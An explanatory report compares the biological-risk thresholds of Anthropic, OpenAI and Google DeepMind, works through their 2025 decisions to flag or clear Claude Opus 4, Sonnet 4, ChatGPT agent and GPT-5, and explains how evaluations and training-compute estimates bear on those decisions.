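# The 2025 biological-risk threshold decisions and the training compute of the models involved

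## What the thresholds are and what training compute measures

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer defines in advance, along with the stronger safeguards it will apply once a model may have reached that level. Several developers have such thresholds for help with biological weapons. Until the spring of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI judged all their models to be below these thresholds. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released at least one model that the company could not confidently place below its threshold, and each added safeguards.

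Did those models take more compute to train than the models the same companies had cleared, and if so, how much more? The answer matters outside the companies because several laws apply to models based on their training compute. It is hard to get because the companies publish their decisions about biological risk but almost never publish their training compute, so the comparison has to combine their decisions with outside estimates of compute.

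### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a level called High for biological and chemical capability. The equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is CBRN uplift 1, where "uplift" means how much better people perform a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Google's baseline comes from a note in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The operative words are these:

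| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "a low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist", with "dual-use scientific protocols" |
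| Towards what | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| Compared with what | "2023-level online resources" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | "not using generative AI systems" |

The thresholds are clearly similar. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes a convergence on "non-expert uplift". It adds that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory. But the thresholds differ in details that could change whether a model is judged to have crossed one.

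The thresholds differ in who receives the help and what outcome it leads to. Anthropic assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start. Google's threshold describes the person by their resources and doesn't mention education. OpenAI's High level covers only known threats, with novel ones reserved for a higher level called Critical, while Google's threshold refers to an event with mass casualties, a later stage than having a weapon. Anthropic's policy words its own threshold in two ways, with "create/obtain and deploy" in the summary table and "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in the appendix. Under the second wording, significant help with a single stage would be enough to meet it.

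The baselines matter most when comparing models. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT, so any help that chatbots have added since then counts as uplift. Anthropic's is 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and the phrase "online resources" leaves unclear whether the baseline includes that year's chatbots. Google names no year and uses the current internet without generative AI. Under all three, a model can cross the threshold even if it is no more helpful than a rival's model already on the market. This makes models easier to compare, because the threshold does not change each time a competitor releases one. Anthropic says in a footnote that its comparison is "hard to make in practice".

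No developer puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum notes in an issue brief on these thresholds that developers must therefore use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much. When one company flags a model and another clears a similar one, the decisions may differ only because the companies judge uplift differently. Comparing two models from the same company reduces this problem.

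The companies have since rewritten some of these texts. Google adopted a third version of its framework in September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Anthropic had reached version 3.1 of its policy by April 2026. The companies made their decisions of May to August 2025 under the earlier wording.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Nobody can test these thresholds directly, because that would mean watching a novice build a weapon. Developers use substitute tests instead, and what they can conclude from each test depends on its design.

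Some tests can only rule out that a model has reached a threshold. They check for something an attacker would need from the model, such as correct answers to hard questions about laboratory work. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it could not give the help the threshold describes. A good score is only weak evidence that it could. Google DeepMind says its own multiple-choice questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

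To show that a model has reached a threshold, a test has to show that the model actually provides the help the threshold describes. The obvious design is a trial in which people with the background specified in the threshold attempt a demanding stand-in for the real task, some with the model and the others with only the baseline resources. The trial measures whether the group with the model does substantially better. Such trials take time and money, and they need enough participants to tell an effect from luck. Even a clear result shows only how much the model helps with the stand-in task. OpenAI uses "deep dives" to check the results of its cheaper automated tests, and it lists laboratory studies and expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of a model) among them.

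*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the assumption behind ruling out a dangerous capability, which is that a model that does not show the capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. That holds only if the testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. Anthropic therefore commits to testing versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse, and to allowing for the tools, extra training and expert prompting that an attacker could realistically add. OpenAI takes similar steps, but still treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Because testing can miss capabilities, a developer needs a comfortable margin before it can call a model safe in this respect.

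If a model does well on the tests that could have ruled the threshold out, but no trial has shown real uplift, the evidence does not establish whether the model has reached the threshold. Most of the 2025 decisions had this third outcome, "not ruled out", and the frameworks differ in how they handle it.

Unless Anthropic can show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" it and apply the next set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), instead of the ordinary ASL-2. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule the risk out. Anthropic later named this the "zone of ambiguity", as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recounts. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed the threshold,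 find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. These options include no default for evidence that stays inconclusive. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, meant to trigger a closer assessment when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

A flag records when a developer could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, though the model may still have been well below it. The timing also depends on the tests, because harder ones might have continued to rule the threshold out for another generation of models. The training compute of the flagged models therefore shows roughly the level at which the tests could no longer rule the threshold out. The compute at which models actually give novices as much help as the threshold describes could be higher.

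This report uses three labels for models. A *flagged* model is one that its developer treated as having reached, or possibly having reached, a biological threshold. A *cleared* model is one that its developer assessed and judged to be below the threshold. An *unassessed* model has no published determination and counts as neither flagged nor cleared. If unassessed models counted as cleared, a very large model that nobody had tested would look like evidence that large models are harmless.

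Developers sometimes clear a new model by comparing it with one they have already evaluated and drawing a conclusion from the difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls these "relative" assessments. Anthropic's policy has a rule of this kind. A new model needs the full set of tests if it has at least four times the "Effective Compute" of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. Otherwise it needs no further testing, unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides that it does.

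### What training compute measures

In this report, training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments and customers' later use of the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, which chipmakers advertise, is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. Large totals are written as powers of ten, so 1e26 means 10 to the power 26.

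Most models get the bulk of their ability from pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems or tasks, and the software strengthens whatever led to a good answer. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

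For pre-training there is a simple formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains as part of the method behind the research group's public database of AI models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training, which takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, its tokens are counted in every pass.

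Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a good worked case because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.8e25, the same figure that Meta gives.

The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are not dense. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its parameters, so the calculation should count only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in its own column, so its headline figure for a model may exclude later stages of training.

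The larger difficulty is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published neither input for the models they flagged, so estimates have to start from something else and are much wider. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for its own estimates span a factor of 3 either way when the developer reports the details, a factor of 10 when the estimate needs some uncertain assumption, and a factor of about 31 when it rests almost entirely on guesses about what is credible. Estimates of the last kind will not reveal a twofold or threefold difference between a flagged model and a cleared one.

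Compute is also only one of the things that make a model more capable. Anthropic's Effective Compute measure therefore includes algorithmic improvements as well as the raw count of FLOP. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. This combines a 4.2-fold annual increase in physical training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a roughly 3-fold gain from improvements applied after training, the last of which is an informal estimate. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounts for about two-fifths of the growth.

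A developer can also make a system more capable without a new pre-training run. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as a model in the same family as its earlier o3, with a web browser and a terminal for running code. Deep Think belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family and follows several lines of thought in parallel before it answers, which uses extra compute on every question. Training compute doesn't include that extra compute. A system's biological score can therefore rise with hardly any increase in training compute, and the comparison has to allow for this.

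### The decisions of 2025

- **February:** Anthropic clears Claude 3.7 Sonnet and releases it under ASL-2.
- **May:** Anthropic flags Claude Opus 4 and releases it under ASL-3. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) the company explains that it "could not rule out" the need for those safeguards. It clears Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside.
- **June:** OpenAI's head of safety systems expects some successors of o3 to reach High, as Fortune (2025) reports. This is a forecast and flags no model.
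- **17 July:** OpenAI flags ChatGPT agent, treating it as High without "definitive evidence" that it meets the definition, in the words of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).
- **1 August:** Google DeepMind flags Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model has reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1, and the company leaves open whether it has reached the critical level.
- **7 August:** OpenAI publishes OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and flags the reasoning model within GPT-5, again treating it as High.

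## Reading Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In May it flagged Claude Opus 4 and cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. Anthropic assessed both May models against the same threshold with the same tests, so they are the best-matched pair of flagged and cleared models from that year. But comparing their training compute is worthwhile only if the distinction Anthropic drew between them is firm.

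### The warning in February

Anthropic concluded in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that its February model was "sufficiently far away" from the CBRN-3 threshold to stay under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests each model and writes a report, a second group looks for weaknesses in the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. This process took more work than usual for 3.7 Sonnet because the early results were mixed, so the two groups went through several rounds of criticism and revision.

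Some of those results were worrying. Novices planned better with the model's help than without it, and the model had begun to match or beat human experts on several automated biology tests. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task, between the 50% below which Anthropic considers the threshold ruled out and the 80% above which it considers it ruled in. But no participant in the human trials produced a convincing plan without critical errors, and biosecurity specialists who questioned the model at length found mistakes that would have prevented success in the real world.

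Anthropic cleared the model on the balance of this evidence but warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It also sped up its work on classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content.

### The planning trial

Only one of the May tests compared people who had a model with people who did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes its design. Anthropic hired outside participants through the firms SepalAI and Mercor. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with no laboratory work. The control group could use basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.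 Nobody received hints on how to use the tools. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the average score of the group with the model by that of the controls. In February it had run the trial twice, once with SepalAI's participants and once with its own employees.

| Trial | Controls | With the model | Uplift |
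|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3.7 Sonnet, SepalAI participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× |
| February, 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× |
| 3.7 Sonnet under Deloitte's later rubric | not published | not published | 1.53× |
| May, Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| May, Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Every participant in May made at least one critical error, with or without Claude. Anthropic's later blog post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the controls.

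Anthropic judged the result against two limits from its threat analysis, which suggested that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Both Claude 4 models were below the lower limit, Opus 4 by about 10%.

The upper limit is odd. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, no model could have reached 5× in this trial, and the highest possible uplift was 4×. Anthropic gives an alternative form of the limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the gain divided by the score with the model. That would fit, because a fivefold uplift then comes to exactly 0.8:

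(5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8

By this definition, Opus 4's raw uplift is (63 − 25) ÷ 63, or about 0.60, and the 2.8× limit corresponds to about 0.64. With these controls and a rubric capped at 100%, the trial could have placed a model in the acceptable range or the uncertain range above it, but it could not have shown significant added risk by Anthropic's own measure. Anthropic has not published the rubric or its range of scores, so outsiders cannot check this.

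Deloitte updated its rubric between the two rounds, which lowered 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from the February figure of about 2.1× to 1.53×. Compared with the revised figure, Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× is 11% higher and Opus 4's is 65% higher. Compared with the February figure, Sonnet 4 would wrongly appear less helpful than 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 only about a fifth more helpful.

Anthropic does not explain what changed in the rubric. The ratio could have fallen because the controls' plans scored better under the new version, or because the plans written with Claude scored worse. The new rubric lowered one model's uplift by nearly 0.6, about twice the distance between Opus 4's uplift and the 2.8× limit, but Anthropic left both limits unchanged. A result this close to a limit depends a good deal on how the graders award points.

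### Why a result under the limit still led to a flag

Anthropic's brief explanation is that Opus 4's result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The trial's size, its design and the policy's wording each help explain why a close result was enough.

With 8 to 10 people in a group, a few strong or weak participants can shift the average noticeably. Anthropic does not define the ± figures it reports for the trial. If they are standard deviations, which is the reading that makes the averages most precise, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation gives a 95% range for Opus 4's uplift of about 1.8× to 3.6×, extending well past the 2.8× limit. Sonnet 4's range is about 1.2× to 2.5×, all of it under the limit. On these assumptions, the trial supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. If the ± figures are standard errors of the averages,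 the trial is much weaker evidence, and chance could account for the whole 21-point gap between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups.

Another reason to be careful with that gap is that the people in the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the one it released. The released Sonnet 4 might have scored closer to Opus 4. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

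The trial is also an imperfect stand-in for a real attempt. Anthropic says that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" because real attempts also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It worked out its uplift limits for the real world and, to be conservative, applied similar limits to the text-based trial. This is conservative if planning is easy and most people would fail at the laboratory work, because uplift on paper would then overstate uplift in practice. But the trial might also understate the help a model gives, because participants had two days and Anthropic expects most of the danger to come from help with slow processes, in which a person returns to the model repeatedly.

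The policy also requires Anthropic to leave headroom for improvements that an attacker could add later, partly in case someone steals the model after testing. Opus 4 was about 10% under the acceptable limit when tested, so an attacker would not need a very large improvement to reach it.

### What the other tests found

In the other evaluations, Opus 4 did much better than its predecessors on long tasks but hardly any better on questions with short answers.

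In the long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. By May there were two of these tasks, both with the same marks of 50% and 80%. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first and 72% on the second, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Opus 4's score on the first task was above 80%, the mark for ruling the threshold in. Anthropic did not treat this as proof, and said only that the results increased its concern.

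The scoring gives some reason for that restraint. The 0.83 is Opus 4's best result out of five attempts, and the second task uses pass@5, which normally gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds. A novice with five answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic makes this argument about a different biology test, where it prefers the average score because an attacker could not verify the answers, but it doesn't apply the argument to the virology tasks.

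Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though both of its scores were in the middle zone, which is too high to rule the threshold out and where Anthropic's rules call for additional evaluation. Anthropic noted that both scores were below the upper mark. It had also cleared 3.7 Sonnet with a middle-zone score, although the February task and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic cleared Claude models in 2025 by judging them to be below the threshold overall, so a cleared model may have had individual test results that didn't rule the threshold out.

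Specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models, with and without their safety training, about difficult stages of weapons development. They reported whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but the exercise had no pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. They found some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and judged it similar to 3.7 Sonnet. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. This expert opinion is hard to quantify, but it supports the trial's finding that the two models differ.

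On the knowledge questions, by contrast, the models had made no progress over several releases. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and graders compared the models' answers with those of people who had doctorates in the field. The threshold was to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which Anthropic put at 27. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did so on 17. In the same document, Anthropic gives a score of 18 for both 3.7 Sonnet and the earlier revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though in its February document it gave 3.7 Sonnet 17.

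A low score on a sound rule-out test should be enough by itself to clear a model, but Anthropic evidently did not trust this test enough to clear Opus 4. It considers the scores unreliable because people grade the answers by hand, and its specialists could see the model giving better help in conversation.

The remaining quizzes had mostly stopped being useful. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research, Opus 4 equalled or beat the human baseline in three of the four parts that Anthropic used, but fell well short on interpreting figures. The threshold required all four, so Opus 4 was formally below it, but Anthropic had already decided in February that LAB-Bench could no longer rule anything out. The Virology Capabilities Test had the same problem, since even 3.7 Sonnet scored above the experts.

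Anthropic also had to check whether Opus 4 reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Its policy requires this check whenever a model moves to ASL-3. On unusual biology problems that Anthropic used as a weak indicator, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37 for Sonnet 4. Specialists thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts substantial help with novel weapons. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 with some confidence.

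### Acting before the answer was known

After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It made this decision before it finished testing Opus 4. Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and that it expected to need practice because the first version would have faults that only show up in use.

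The plan also affected the testing. In May, Anthropic concentrated on ruling out the higher threshold for both models and CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4. It put less effort into ruling out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, which was going to have ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

This makes Opus 4 weaker evidence. A company learns more from failing to clear a model if it tried hard to clear it than if it had already arranged to manage without a clearance. Anthropic might have flagged its next large model in May 2025 even if the results had been somewhat milder. Still, there is evidence for the flag. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in the planning trial, on both virology tasks and in the specialists' judgement, and Anthropic could have applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 too if it had wanted to be cautious regardless of results.

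Anthropic favoured caution because failing to flag a dangerous model could do far more harm than flagging a safe one. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that when Anthropic is unsure it wants to "bias towards caution". He contrasted an attack that kills ten or a hundred people with a pandemic that kills millions. The new classifiers that came with the flag add a moderate amount of computation and sometimes block legitimate questions, but they cover a narrow range of content, and vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

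Ho and Berg reached a similar view from outside Anthropic. They examined eight developers' biological tests and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests leave out much of what sceptics consider the real obstacles, especially physical skill and access to a laboratory. But Ho and Berg also found the danger too plausible to rule out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. Their argument supports the safeguards, but it doesn't support a claim that Opus 4 could enable amateurs to make such weapons.

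### "Reached" and "treated as reached"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards meant for models that pass CBRN-3, while saying it did not know whether the model had passed. The phrase "ASL-3 model" is therefore easy to misread as a finding about what the model can do.

The difference also matters to a criticism made in May 2025, that Anthropic had dropped a promise. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. If it was only treating Opus 4 as though the model had reached ASL-3, that commitment arguably did not yet apply. The policy in force in May 2025 set out the CBRN-4 threshold but left the safeguards for it to a future update. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that, since a revision in October 2024, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards.

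On the narrower question of Opus 4, Anthropic has a good defense under its policy. The policy required the same safeguards and the same check for ASL-4 whether or not the model had passed the threshold, and Anthropic applied the safeguards and did the check. In its formal documents, it also avoided claiming more than it knew, and Kaplan told Perrigo that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

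That settles whether Anthropic followed its rules, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the flag as a measurement. A model that had clearly passed CBRN-3 and a model that Anthropic had only been unable to rule out would both have appeared under ASL-3, with the same safeguards. To tell them apart, a reader has to consult the determination, where Anthropic says that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks".

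### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

Anthropic appears never to have published a final finding on Opus 4. In May 2025 it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3, and warned that such assessments take longer as models get closer to a threshold. In September it still called the decision precautionary, and said the Opus 4 family was so far the only one for which it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers.

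Anthropic had very little of the laboratory evidence that might have decided the matter. In 2024 it had run a small pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to provide more than a hint, and it was run before Opus 4 existed. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory study.

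By February 2026 the company had stopped expecting a clear answer of this kind. In a post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so those tests left the level of risk unclear. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results "remain ambiguous". Such studies also took so long that the company had released more powerful models by the time they ended. Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

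Anthropic nevertheless kept the categories. In a risk report published under the new policy, it lists separate safeguards for "ASL-2 models" and "ASL-3 models" against the production of known chemical and biological weapons.

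## Reading OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In May 2025 Anthropic flagged one of two models that had performed differently in its tests. OpenAI's decisions are harder to use for estimating how much compute it takes to reach the threshold. Up to April 2025 OpenAI judged all its models to be below High for biology, including o1, deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. It then flagged ChatGPT agent in July and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, in August. On most biological tests, neither did much better than o3. If OpenAI changed the label because it had become more cautious, the change is weak evidence of how much compute the threshold requires.

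### Ratings under the first framework

The earlier ratings use the four levels that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Under that framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower.

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web at length and writes reports. It used an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing. OpenAI's *Deep research* system card, from February 2025, rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It would have been rated High if it could meaningfully help novices create one. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of this, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future.

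For o1 and GPT-4.5, the release rule shows only that the risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. A model with High capability could in principle have qualified for release if its safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its most advanced models so far, "even without safeguards in place", were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both models were already out by then, so both count as cleared. GPT-4.5 is especially useful for the compute comparison because it was OpenAI's largest model when it was released.

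### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Three changes affect how the biology ratings compare.

- OpenAI now decides first whether a model's capability is High, and then whether the safeguards are good enough to release it. A High model can therefore go on sale.
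- Low and Medium no longer exist.
- The category covers only biological and chemical threats. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to a list of areas for further research.

In both versions, the central idea of High is meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* of 16 April (OpenAI, 2025) repeats the February passage about being on the cusp almost word for word. The revision also can't explain why OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent after clearing o3, because OpenAI assessed both under the new version.

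An old Medium rating is comparable to a later finding of "below High" if the only question is whether OpenAI flagged the model, but the comparison is less useful for ranking the cleared models. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, the same finding that had led to deep research's Medium rating. Under the new framework, the formal result was only that they "do not reach the High threshold". A model that had just begun to help experts would now get the same result as one that could almost help novices. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regrets the loss of the lower levels because they had helped outsiders think about how dangerous different models were.

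One reason OpenAI gave for the revision was that it could release better models more often, because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". If so, a model could approach the biological threshold without a much larger training run.

### The forecast of June 2025

On 18 June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its executives gave reporters the same warning, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) stressed the danger from people with little understanding of what they were doing. OpenAI said that o3 and its other current models remained below the threshold.

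By then OpenAI had applied early versions of its planned safeguards to o3 and many other models. Automated monitors looked for risky biological activity and blocked answers that seemed unsafe, and human reviewers examined some cases. OpenAI said this early use had helped it fix problems in its systems and in the reviewers' work. It therefore had existing safeguards to build on when it made its decision on ChatGPT agent a month later.

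OpenAI also admitted that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It was investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless substitute tasks, but it did not want to wait for the results before adding safeguards.

### The wording of the two flags

When OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent on 17 July, it said it had no definitive evidence but cited "an incremental improvement" over its previous models, which were already close to the High threshold. It argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together bring a model across the threshold.

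This is a reasonable argument for flagging some model in the series. A company that compares each model only with the last one, and waits for a large jump, could pass a threshold without noticing. But the argument doesn't determine which model to flag, since it would also have supported flagging o3 in April or waiting for the model after ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI repeated the disclaimer for gpt-5-thinking in August but gave a different reason. It said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, which might be more capable. It also said the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help. Taken literally, this puts gpt-5-thinking just below the threshold, where OpenAI had put deep research and o3 when it cleared them.

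The August flag is therefore weaker evidence about capability than the July one. OpenAI applied it to gpt-5-thinking with or without a parallel-computation setting like Deep Think's. The company also ran its biological tests in that setting, because the model was near the threshold and the extra compute could raise some scores.

### How the scores compare

OpenAI reported no trial comparing how novices perform with and without any of these three models, so it has no result comparable to that of Anthropic's planning trial. Its tests compare the models' answers with those of human experts, so at best they can show that a model has not reached the threshold.

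OpenAI ran four tests on all three models. For most of them it used versions without refusal training.

| Test | Human baseline | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a threat | none given | above 20% in every category, with browsing | above 20% in every category | combines information across all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% average; 22.1% expert median on a harder version | above both baselines | above 40%, no higher than earlier models | above 22.1% on the harder version |
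| ProtocolQA, 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | 42% median expert, 54% expert consensus | 43% as first published, later corrected to below 42% | below 42%, but the highest of the three | below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge, learned mainly through practice | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% expert consensus | between the two baselines, the highest of the three | between the two baselines | between the two baselines |

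Neither flagged model passed any expert baseline that o3 had not already passed. On the virology questions, even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average, so comparing scores with that average could no longer distinguish between OpenAI's newer models.

The clearest sign of progress is on ProtocolQA, where ChatGPT agent scored highest. But o3 originally scored 43%, above the median expert's 42%, and OpenAI cleared it anyway. OpenAI later lowered o3's score after further work on contamination, which here means a model finding answers online instead of working them out. After the correction, all three models were below the median expert. With 108 questions and a score of around 40%, the 95% margin of error for a single model is roughly 9 percentage points either way, so scoring just above or below 42% means little.

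Contamination is a particular problem for a model that browses, because it can copy a published answer and get a score that overstates its skill at solving problems. Finding the answer might still help a novice, especially if the source is obscure. But OpenAI's baseline already includes the search tools of 2021, so a found answer counts as uplift only if a novice with those tools would not have found it, or would not have found it quickly enough. None of the question sets measures this uplift separately.

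For GPT-5, OpenAI added a test called TroubleshootingBench, made from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists wrote down from their own practice. Each procedure came with three questions about a mistake in carrying it out. The test was meant to measure practical knowledge that a model could not look up. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two questions out of 156.

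On OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking were about as capable as o3. If OpenAI had decided on these scores alone, it would have had little reason to label them differently from o3.

### What the outside testers found

SecureBio, which also helped Anthropic develop tests, found a larger difference between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Eight of its staff used a version of the agent without refusal training. According to OpenAI's summary of their report, the agent performed at roughly o3's level on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. The testers thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that a malicious person would find useful.

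The main numerical evidence comes from the results on ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio's World-Class Biology test. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would score four or more about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its higher score.

But SecureBio chose questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. It did this to test whether the agent could do things that o3 could not, so the results provide little evidence of the two models' overall ability. In the tests for GPT-5, o3 scored 44.1% on World-Class Biology, nearly three times its rate on those ten questions.

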